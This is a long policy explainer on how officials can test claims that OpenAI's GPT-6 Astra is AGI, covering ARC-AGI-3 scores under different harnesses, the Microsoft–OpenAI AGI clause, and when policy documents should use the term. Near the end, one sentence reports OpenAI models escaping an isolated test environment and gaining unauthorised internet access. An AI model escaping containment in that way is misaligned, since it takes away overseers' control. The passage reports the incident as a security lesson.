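OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but that users could decide for themselves whether Astra qualified. He ended with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived, without any such hedge. An official who had to brief a minister the next morning had no agreed test to apply, but could still have checked the claim by asking five questions:

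1. Which definition of AGI is the claimant using?
2. What evidence does that definition require, and how much of it exists?
3. Who ran the tests, and under what conditions?
4. What does the claimant gain if people believe the claim?
5. What follows, in law or in practice, if the claim is true?

### The definition and the evidence

Huang did not define AGI. According to TechSpot, he had already declared in March of that year that AGI had been reached, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. OpenAI had not yet released Astra at that point, so the model cannot have been necessary for AGI as he meant it then.

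Brockman's position is less clear. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI a "blurry" thing. He said OpenAI's founders had expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but it had not happened that way. He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. This is a prediction about opinion, so testing it would require a survey rather than an examination of Astra. He could also have used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which refers to most economically valuable work. Checking a claim under that definition would require comparing Astra with workers across the economy, and he did not offer such a comparison.

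The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, responded by comparing Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. The first test is Alan Turing's imitation game, which a machine passes if judges cannot tell its conversation from a person's. The evidence cited for this test comes from earlier GPT models, including GPT-4.5, which persuaded judges that it was human 73% of the time in a March 2025 trial. Astra could probably do as well, but if this test were enough, AGI would have arrived at least a year and a half before the launch.

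The next row is the Lovelace Test, which a system passes by producing something its designers cannot explain from its design. The evidence here also comes from earlier models. When the test was proposed, programmers could usually explain their programs' output. Developers of large language models rarely can, even for routine answers, so the test may now be too easy to mean much.

Several other proposed tests require a body. Steve Wozniak's coffee test would measure Astra together with the robot it was connected to, and the robot might cause a failure. Nilsson's employment test requires evidence about whole jobs. The closest evidence for Astra is OpenAI's published scores, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. None of these scores shows how Astra compares with people unless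 people have taken the same test. For example, 41.4% on AutomationBench would be superhuman if skilled workers averaged 20%, but poor if they averaged 95%.

A claim also has to be about one system. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof that would solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra's part was to formalise and verify it, though many readers will have credited Astra with the discovery. The AGI Society rightly treats the two models separately, because a company could otherwise claim AGI by combining the best results of a dozen specialised systems.

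People who deny that AGI has arrived should face the same questions. Within hours of Huang's claim, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus correctly replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus prefers a list of ten very different tasks that he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, where success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that Marcus had earlier helped to write the ten-domain definition based on human psychology, and that several of the newer tasks look more like superintelligence. The objection is fair if Marcus is using the tasks as a minimum for AGI, but if he is using them only as strong evidence, a system could fail them and still be AGI.

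### Why Astra had two scores

The most widely quoted evidence for the claim was Astra's score of 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with OpenAI's harness. With the standard harness it scored 62.7%, and the difference comes from what the model could remember. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, gives both scores.

Each puzzle is a game played in turns, and the software sends the model a new request for each step. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, so the model loses anything else it has worked out. OpenAI's harness, called an adapter, keeps this work as well and condenses the record when it gets too long.

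ARC Prize ran both versions at several settings of "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
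| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly affects the score. Constantin reports that Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning switched off, 34 points more than at maximum effort with the standard harness. More effort made the runs cheaper because the model finished the games in fewer moves.

A pass mark therefore means little unless the rule also names the harness, the reasoning setting, and probably a spending limit. If a law set the mark at 60% on the standard harness, Astra would pass at maximum effort and fail one setting lower. The right harness depends on the purpose. The standard one suits comparisons between models because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The adapter better represents the product as a whole, but ARC Prize describes the reasoning it preserves as opaque, so outsiders such as inspectors can see that it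 helps but cannot read it.

Many reports of the launch exaggerated the improvement by comparing scores from different harnesses. They set Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

ARC Prize does not regard even a perfect score as proof of AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its puzzles test only a sample of those skills. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which is good evidence that it learns games of this kind efficiently. It is weaker evidence that Astra could learn to nurse a patient or run a building site as efficiently. *The Relativity of AGI* argues formally that high performance on one distribution of tasks does not carry over to every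 other distribution.

### What the claimant gains

Huang's post said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and that 400,000 more would come online next. He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller's company, Crusoe, built the data centre there. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and that Crusoe was raising about $3 billion from investors. Both companies benefit if people think the next data centre will house something historic.

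The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. He argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He knew the model better than Huang did and had less to gain from saying this, since a slowdown would reduce OpenAI's sales. His essay is better evidence than Huang's post of how OpenAI's researchers saw their position, though it does not settle whether Astra is AGI.

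A company's interest in a claim is a reason to check it but doesn't show whether it is true, and rivals have interests too. Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" and is now Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, said in September that it was premature to declare AGI. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute he helps to lead defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, a high standard that no competitor has met. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, because mastering language opened up an unlimited range of tasks. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser) quotes him alongside Goertzel, who had been using Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster. Legg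 and Agüera y Arcas disagree mainly about the definition of AGI, and Google's commercial interest cannot explain both opinions because they both work there.

### The case made in Nature

Seven months before Astra, four academics with no model to sell argued in the journal *Nature* that AGI already existed. Unlike Huang, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks started by defining a system with general intelligence as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They did not require a machine to be perfect or to master every field, because no person meets those requirements. They also did not require it to work like a brain or be superintelligent.

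Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence for AGI. The lowest is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The middle tier is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few humans achieve. Chen and his colleagues judged that the best models of early 2026 had reached the first two. They argued that it is unfair to demand more of a machine, because we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence and without looking inside their heads.

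In one of the best replies, in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagines an enormous table that lists a good answer to every possible question. A machine that looked up its answers in the table would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Behaviour is therefore only evidence of intelligence, and its strength depends on what else we know. If a student passes an algebra exam, we can infer a lot about her other abilities because we know a lot about how people learn and think. We can infer less when a language model passes the same exam, so it is not prejudice to treat the two differently.

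For a policymaker, Maudlin's argument has less force against the claim that AGI has been reached than against inferring it from test results. If a machine can actually do nearly all cognitive tasks, its effects on employment are the same whether or not it deserves to be called intelligent. But officials can test only a sample of those tasks, and the algebra exam shows why they should be slow to generalise from that sample.

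Another philosopher, Daniel Story, found an inconsistency in the comment. Chen and his colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but when critics say that some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body, they accuse the critics of bias towards humans. A brilliant alien that communicated only by radio might still fail the comment's own definition. Chen and his colleagues could fix this by limiting the definition to tasks that need no body, as many others do, but their claim would then be narrower.

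*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters outside philosophy because companies and governments have attached promises, investments and fears to "AGI" that a finding of general intelligence would not justify.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that the original idea of AGI required robust performance in unfamiliar situations, and that benchmark scores do not show this. Their most useful evidence is a comparison of how people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident verdicts. An examiner who looked only at the ratings would have missed this difference, which could matter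 a great deal to a newsroom or a court.

Other parts of their reply are now out of date. They wrote that models struggled with reasoning over long tasks, and they gave little weight to AI's proofs of isolated open problems in mathematics. They attributed those proofs mainly to quickly searching and recombining known techniques. By the autumn, agents were finishing jobs that take a skilled programmer a day or more, and AI had proved some of the best-known conjectures in mathematics. The economic studies they cite mostly concern earlier systems. Their complaint about unreliable judgment may still hold for current models, but someone would have to repeat the comparison to find out.

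### A contract that depended on the answer

For several years, a declaration of AGI would have had large legal consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. Under the resulting agreement, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), traces how the clause's wording changed.

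The charter's definition was too vague to support such a clause, since billions of dollars would have depended on the meaning of "most economically valuable work". In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a different test in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion in total. This test makes more sense as a contract term than as a definition of intelligence, because investors would get their promised return before they lost their rights. Commentators mocked it as a definition, with some reason. The parties could still have argued over a forecast, because the test referred to the ability to generate profits. The agreement was confidential, so the public could not read the test.

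It also mattered who decided whether AGI had been reached, because declaring it would let OpenAI regain control of its technology, to Microsoft's disadvantage. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies announced that the contractual definition of AGI and the process remained the same.

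Microsoft and OpenAI changed the deal again two months later. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that its licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Quartz (2026) concluded that Microsoft no longer needs to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI before working out what the companies owe each other.

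When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September, his words had no known effect on the Microsoft contract. A year earlier, they might have started a dispute. The contract had provided for the panel for about six months, and there is no public sign that the panel ever had a declaration to verify. OpenAI and Microsoft had excellent lawyers and good reason to want a workable test for AGI, but they ended up using calendar dates and a cap on payments, which are easy to check.

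OpenAI did act on a different threshold in September. It had designated Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that the model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The company delayed the release for more safety tests and limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. It could take these steps without deciding whether Astra was AGI.

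### What a public body would need

If a parliament asked an agency to rule on a claim like Huang's, the agency would first need to know the purpose of its ruling. Aguilera Briones, whose 2026 framework is the most developed proposal for judging such claims, distinguishes a definition meant to settle a public dispute from one meant to trigger precautions. Wrongly ruling that AGI has been reached does limited harm if the only result is an extra inspection, but much more if it ends a company's rights under a contract. A ruling that would end those rights should therefore require stronger evidence.

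The framework then rates the definition itself as low, partial or high on five points:

- whether competent people applying the test would agree on the result;
- whether it requires breadth across different fields, fixed in advance;
- whether it states how much autonomy the system must have;
- whether it specifies whom or what the system is compared with;
- whether results remain comparable over time.

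The framework gives no total score, so an excellent test cannot make up for a vague comparison group. Aguilera Briones rates the OpenAI charter "partial" on all five criteria. The approach behind the ARC puzzles is rated "high" on three criteria and "partial" on autonomy. It is also rated "partial" on stability, because scores on one version of the puzzles are not comparable with scores on the next. Huang's post would not get a rating, since the framework excludes uses of the term with no measurable content. An agency could adopt that rule immediately by returning claims that lack a definition to the people who made them.

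To meet the requirement of stability, the agency should publish its definition and pass mark before it sees any results, and apply later changes only to systems it has not yet tested. This protects developers from critics who raise the standard after each success, and it protects the public from developers who choose a benchmark because their model has just done well on it.

Nobody has shown that the framework works in practice. No one has tested whether independent assessors would reach the same ratings as its author, and the demonstration uses an invented claim rather than Astra or any other system from 2026. The framework also treats contractual triggers, such as the Microsoft clause, only as a governance question and does not rate them. An agency could use the framework as a checklist for its own definition, but would be unwise to rely on its ratings to defend a ruling in court.

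To test the claim, the agency needs powers that no framework can supply. It must be able to demand the exact version of the system that the claim is about, with the tools and memory that customers get, and run it on tasks the developer has not seen. The computing bill need not be an obstacle, because the most expensive ARC run in the table above cost less than $50,000. Recruiting people to do the same tasks would probably cost more, especially if the system is compared with skilled workers in dozens of occupations. The assessors should not own shares in AI companies or have public bets on the outcome. Both the developer and its critics should be able to appeal.

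A ruling should name the version tested and lapse when the developer changes that version substantially. The agency should also be able to answer "not shown", because if it can only say yes or no, it will have to guess whenever the evidence covers half the tasks. "Not shown" would have been the right answer for Astra under the charter's definition, based on the evidence published by 10 September 2026. The agency could still have confirmed the narrower claim that Astra learns unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than the median person who tried them.

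## Deciding whether a policy document should use the term

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did not mention AGI. CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary from a Washington security think tank, welcomed the omission and called AGI an arbitrary term that is perhaps relevant to industry insiders. AEI's *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient* disagreed, arguing that the plan left the country exposed to machines that might one day outthink their makers and act against their wishes.

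A policy document can use "AGI" and define it, use a substitute such as "general-purpose AI" or "frontier AI", or name the capability at issue, such as breaking into computer networks without human help. The best option depends on the document's purpose, so a ministry may need different words in its vision statement and its bill.

### Six traps

The most systematic case against the term comes from Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good goals, which they think talk of AGI makes worse:

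- Illusion of Consensus: people share a word and assume that they share a goal.
- Supercharging Bad Science: vague concepts lead to poorly designed experiments and claims that nobody can refute.
- Presuming Value-Neutrality: people present a political or ethical choice as a technical one.
- Goal Lottery: a goal wins because of money, circumstances or luck instead of merit.
- Generality Debt: people rely on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for.
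- Normalized Exclusion: affected communities and relevant experts have no part in setting the goals.

Generality Debt, the least familiar of these, comes from postponing decisions about how a system may be used. If a welfare office buys a "general" assistant before deciding whether caseworkers may use it to refuse benefits, it will still have to decide, and the decision will be harder once thousands of cases depend on the software.

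The paper addresses researchers choosing what to build. A government document can mention AGI without making it a goal, just as a flood plan mentions floods. The Goal Lottery is therefore mainly a problem for documents that set goals. The Illusion of Consensus can affect any document that uses the term.

### The term has no agreed meaning

*AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) describes definitions of AGI as "all over the map". Two ministers could sign a paper on "preparing for AGI" while one is thinking of automated call centres and the other of an enemy that can outwit any general. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that such differences in meaning allow "conceptual arbitrage", in which developers pursue their own version of a goal while outsiders assume the system achieves something else.

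The term can also draw officials into a philosophical dispute. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the claim in *Nature* that AGI already exists comes from functionalism, a theory that explains the mind by what it does. An official who uses the term when discussing staffing may end up having to defend that theory.

However, governments regularly make policy about concepts whose meaning people dispute. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the view that disagreement about the meaning of privacy is useful because it lets the concept adapt to new technology. Legislators have required companies to delete records or report leaks without an agreed definition of privacy. The lack of an agreed meaning is a good reason to define AGI wherever it appears, but a weak reason to ban the term. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that even a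 careful definition cannot remove the term's cultural associations, and that interested parties will project utopias and dystopias onto it. They are probably right about speeches and press releases, whose audiences rarely see a definition, but the problem is smaller in a long technical study.

*AGI is not a milestone* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) argues that the usual complaint about definitions misses the point, because the arrival of AGI should be obvious if it were such a momentous milestone. The paper holds that no capability threshold leads to sudden impacts and that a company's declaration of AGI gives policymakers nothing to act on. Brockman's and Huang's announcements in September 2026 support the claim about declarations, since no known law or contract changed when they were made. But even steady improvement can reach a point where somebody has to act. OpenAI delayed Astra's release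 because of what the model could do to well-defended computer systems, which is a reason to name that capability in a policy document.

### The term serves companies that want money or lighter rules

*The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". One of its examples is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who dismissed concern about the harm data centres do to the climate. He argued that people are not organised to solve climate change, so the best hope is to build more data centres and let AGI solve it. People can use this kind of argument to excuse almost any harm, because nobody can check the promised benefit in advance. AI Now also accuses governments of using the race to AGI as an excuse to neglect the effects of existing systems.

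*The Myth of AGI*, published by Tech Policy Press and written by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, makes a similar charge. It opens with a promise by Masayoshi Son, the chief executive of the investment company SoftBank, that AGI was coming "very, very soon". Son made the promise in January 2025 at President Trump's press conference for Stargate, an AI infrastructure investment. Bender and Hanna call AGI "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. CNAS, whose priorities are very different from AI Now's, adds that predictions of vanishing entry-level jobs alarm students, parents and teachers, and that this brings the companies more users, data and revenue.

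Parts of AI Now's argument are weak. It treats warnings of catastrophe as promotion because they make the products look powerful. If promises and warnings are both marketing, it is hard to see what a company could say that would contradict the theory. AI Now also relies on the limits of early-2025 models and discounts FrontierMath as a test of a narrow ability to answer closed questions. Models have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades, so officials can no longer dismiss a claim about AI on the grounds that the products are shallow.

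Hype also doesn't depend on the term "AGI". AI Now recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s, before the term was popular. Its supporters promised new military capabilities and warned of Japanese dominance, but it failed even on its own terms.

A treasury can ask an applicant to restate a funding request without the term. "We need ten power stations to reach AGI" might become "We need ten power stations to run software that will process every tax return by 2030". Officials can then ask for evidence that the software will do this. An applicant who cannot say what the software will do, and by when, has not given the treasury a reason to spend money.

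### The term distracts from present harms

Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, written in March 2025 by a co-author of the paper on the six traps, describes AGI as a thought exercise that distracts from better-defined goals. It cites a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% of respondents prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. The poll shows what researchers want to work on, but not that talk of AGI has made anyone neglect a present harm.

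Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one version of the argument directly. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not adjust the hypotheses to fit the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described present harms such as bias and misinformation, or described benefits. They then rated how much various risks worried them.

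The catastrophe headlines increased participants' concern about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms, which worried them much more overall. This is evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more concern about catastrophe means less about present harms. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* notes that Hoes described existential risk as "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper. Any bias she had was probably against people who warn about existential risk, whose position the result helps. In a University of Zurich statement, Gilardi concluded that public debate should not be "either-or".

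These experiments are good evidence about public opinion, at least shortly after people read a headline, but weaker evidence about governments. A ministry has a limited number of lawyers, so a bill on AGI can delay a bill on biased hiring software even if the minister and the voters care about both. The experiments also tested headlines about catastrophe, not the use of the term "AGI" in a policy document. Researchers could test whether work on AGI diverts governments from present harms by comparing how many hours inspectors spent on existing systems before and after a government opened an AGI office. Until someone does, a ministry that writes about AGI can answer the objection by publishing its budget for present harms alongside the document.

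### The term hides choices about whose values count

When a strategy promises that AGI will "benefit everyone", somebody has decided what counts as a benefit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues question whether the $100 billion profit test that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly adopted would lead to the most useful products, especially for minorities. AI Now argues that talk of AGI turns people who build or use AI tools into authorities on medicine, education and work, while nurses, parents and workers appear only as people the transformation will happen to. It cites a paper in *Nature* claiming that an automated laboratory had discovered more than 40 new materials. Two materials chemists then criticised the paper for missing systematic errors that took knowledge of chemistry to see.

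The alternatives to "AGI" also contain value judgments. "Frontier AI" directs attention to a few large developers and away from a cheap program that wrongly stops people's benefits. A list of dangerous capabilities that includes cyberattack but omits the manipulation of lonely people also reflects a priority. Whichever term it uses, the document needs to state its purpose and name the people its authors consulted. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would include users, affected communities, experts from other fields and the workers who label training data among those people.

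### The term invites sweeping controls

In the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, the internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller (2025) calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". If he is right, rules designed to prevent AGI would have no real target, but everyone with enough computers would still have to obey them.

This concern predates the current AI boom. When the White House asked for comments on AI in 2016, Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a policy institute, urged officials not to use alarming terms while nobody could quantify the risk of a runaway machine. Stephen Smith, responding for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, warned against curtailing research because of "false perceptions of threat". Their fear is understandable, because if the imagined harm is unlimited, even a tiny probability of it seems to justify any measure,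 and when the term is vague, that measure can be applied to almost any program.

Proposals for strong measures often accompany the term. AEI's commentary, for example, passes on a call for tighter controls on computing power and oversight of data centres. But a control becomes sweeping mainly because its scope is vague. A rule for "systems approaching AGI" might cover a university's translation software, while a rule for models that can help to design a pathogen would not, however strict its requirements. Whether the danger justifies strict requirements is a separate question from which term to use.

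AI Now fears that the term excuses inaction, while Mueller fears too much intervention. Both could be right, since AI Now itself describes an American policy that combines regulatory inaction at home with increasingly aggressive export controls. Because the term can be used to support both inaction and intervention, it is a poor argument for either.

### The case for using the term

Developers say they are trying to build AGI. Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, notes that OpenAI announced a plan in 2024 to achieve it within five years, though experts at Meta and Anthropic quibble with the word. A parliament can hardly question such a company about its central purpose without using the term. But a government can accurately report this aim without committing itself to the aim or the definition, for example by writing "OpenAI aims to build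 AGI, which it defines as follows."

A second argument concerns regulation by sector. *The Wicked Nature of AGI* (Doker, 2025) treats AGI as a separate governance problem because it would not be tied to any set of tasks. In planning theory, a "wicked" problem is one that people cannot define conclusively or solve permanently. Sector regulators, however, approve products for stated uses. A health regulator might approve a program that reads scans, and a financial regulator one that assesses loans, without either noticing that both use the same model. A flaw in the model could then affect hospitals and banks at the same time. If the model could also write malicious software, neither regulator would have a reason to test for that ability.

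These examples justify attention to generality, but the term "general-purpose AI" already describes that. The argument for "AGI" is stronger in employment policy. In the past, workers who lost their jobs to machines could often retrain for other occupations. If AI matched people in most occupations at about the same time, retraining might fail because few better jobs would remain. A ministry looking at one sector at a time could miss this. "General-purpose AI" does not describe this situation, since a system can be general and mediocre.

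Planners also need a word for a large change in capability. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd explain why a programme at RAND, an American policy research organisation, plans for AGI even though they accept that its threshold may be unknowable. They expect increasingly advanced AI to transform economies and armed forces whether or not a company has crossed it.

A more exact term will often meet this need better. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, considers "AGI" almost useless by now. In her experience, people use it either to predict a sudden change in the world or to say that AI still has a long way to go. For the first use, she recommends naming the milestone that would cause the change, such as fully automated AI research or AI that is as adaptable as humans, and explaining why it would. Participants in an expert meeting held by the Federation of American Scientists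 (2026) similarly wanted to know whether systems could automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods or shape military outcomes.

Toner also mocks "general-purpose artificial intelligence" as a replacement for "artificial general intelligence", because the two phrases are easy to confuse. Writers who use the substitute should state that they do not mean human-level ability. "AGI" remains useful as a label for several milestones when nobody knows which will come first.

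### A wargame in which the definition changed the advice

In about a year, RAND ran 52 sessions with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, based on nine imaginary crises on the way to AGI. Girven, who described the exercises for RAND, reports that each session lasted two hours and that participants spent more than 1,400 hours in total, or about 13 people per session.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, analyse six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots". A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the players must recommend a course of action to the president:

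1. American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months.
2. A leading American AI company then asks for direct government support. It has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI.

The players' recommendations depended on their attitudes to risk and on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who expected AGI to give its first owner an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing normal government procedures. Players who emphasised safety were willing to give up some advantage over China in return for an understanding with Beijing, while those more afraid of falling behind wanted to hinder China or speed up American development.

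Two advisers could read the same intelligence report and disagree completely about what to do because they define AGI differently. Suppose one defines it as software that matches an office worker. Companies would take years to adopt it, so a three-month review would do little harm. If the other defines it as a system that can rapidly improve itself and disable an enemy's defences, the same review might come too late.

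Six sessions are not much evidence, and Predd and colleagues describe tendencies without saying how many players held each view. The players also brought their own definitions. Those definitions may have shaped their advice, or players who already wanted an aggressive policy may have preferred a definition that justified one. RAND could test whether definitions affect advice by randomly assigning different ones to players. In the meantime, anyone writing a briefing paper can reduce the confusion with little effort by stating a definition, and how much time it leaves for action, next to every recommendation that depends on them.

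### The White House judgement of 2016

The White House addressed the same question in an October 2016 report on the future of AI. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reproduces the main passages in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The White House treated "General AI" as another name for AGI and defined it by comparison with a person. It concluded that long-term worries about machines far more intelligent than people "should have little impact on current policy".

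Of the reasons given in the 2016 White House report, the one about timing has held up worst. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* agreed with private-sector experts that General AI was at least decades away, and described "a broad chasm" between it and existing systems. Even in 2016, this was more confident than the report's evidence allowed. A footnote gave 2030, only 14 years away, as the early end of expert opinion, and the report cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave human-level AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040. Ten years later, people dispute whether Astra is already AGI, and no government can safely count on decades of notice.

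The officials also argued that near-term policy should be almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. This still holds for measures that are useful in any case, such as improving computer security and hiring staff who understand AI, but not for measures that require major sacrifices to address the most extreme dangers. Delaying a profitable model or giving up an advantage over China makes much more sense if the fears have some basis. The RAND players who disagreed about the danger also disagreed about what to do.

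Their practical advice has held up better. They recommended preparing for speculative risks by addressing milder ones, including current security and safety problems, while funding research on more advanced systems. In comments to the White House, Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute had suggested studying how to supervise a system when feedback is sparse and how to stop it from resisting human interference. Most products in 2016 were far from having these problems. A later CNAS article describes OpenAI models that escaped an isolated test environment and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Experience with ordinary computer security directly helps in such a case.

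The officials were also right to recommend monitoring, though not every suggested milestone was a good guide. Researchers had told them to look for a robot that could do a full range of housework as well as a person, a single method that worked in many areas, or progress in applying what a system learned in one task to others. Language models achieved much of the second and third while robots still struggled with laundry, so an official who watched only for the robot would have missed the change. President Obama thought it somewhat prudent to consider such benchmarks, but he spoke of three to five decades and of children or grandchildren who would see general intelligence coming.

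The officials used the term "General AI" sensibly in the report. They defined it, discussed it briefly and did not make any legal duty depend on it. Their serious mistake was a forecast, which they could have made using any other term.

### A rule by type of document

The more directly a document requires people to act, the less it should depend on "AGI".

A **vision statement** sets goals, so the objections of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues apply fully to it. A government that says "We will win the race to AGI" adopts a goal that companies chose and gives voters no way to judge success. If it hosts such companies, it may need to state its position on their aim, which it can do in one sentence that attributes the term to them. It should state its own goals as results, such as a cancer diagnosis within a week. "Advanced AI" is an acceptable substitute where no duty or budget depends on the wording.

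The term is most useful in a **foresight study**, because existing surveys and scenarios use it and the study may need one heading for changes that could arrive in any order. The study should work through at least two definitions and state how much warning there would be under each. If it is more about effects on society than the nature of the machine, "transformative AI" may fit better. If the argument depends on one milestone, such as fully automated AI research, the study should name it.

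A **risk register** lists hazards, with a likelihood, an official responsible and a planned response for each. Nobody can sensibly fill in these details for "AGI", because it covers everything from unemployment to loss of control. An entry such as "a public model enables an amateur to shut down a hospital network" is much easier to assign and prepare for. "Frontier AI" can replace "AGI" as a chapter heading. Loss of control should have its own entry and its own official, since otherwise each department may assume that another is responsible. American federal agencies have an extra reason to name capabilities, because the label they must use, "Super Intelligence", covers all AI and doesn't indicate how dangerous a system is.

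In a **statute**, the meaning of a disputed word can determine who pays a fine. Microsoft and OpenAI eventually stopped making their contract depend on AGI, and a legislature would face the same difficulty with less freedom to renegotiate. A capability is usually the best trigger if an agency can test for it. A legal category such as "general-purpose AI" works when the duties should apply to many models regardless of their capability level, as the section on drafting explains. A provision that only orders a study can still use "AGI" if it defines the term.

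A **treaty** may need the term in its preamble, where governments describe a shared concern before they have agreed on details. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a unifying goal can be necessary for collective action, citing the climate crisis as an example. The 1992 climate convention committed its parties to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate without setting a numerical limit, and the Paris Agreement added temperature limits 23 years later. The binding articles of an AI treaty need criteria that inspectors can check, such as a tested capability or an amount of computing power. Otherwise, each side could use its own definition of AGI and accuse the other of cheating. "Frontier AI" would be a risky substitute in those articles, because a model can leave that category when a better one appears.

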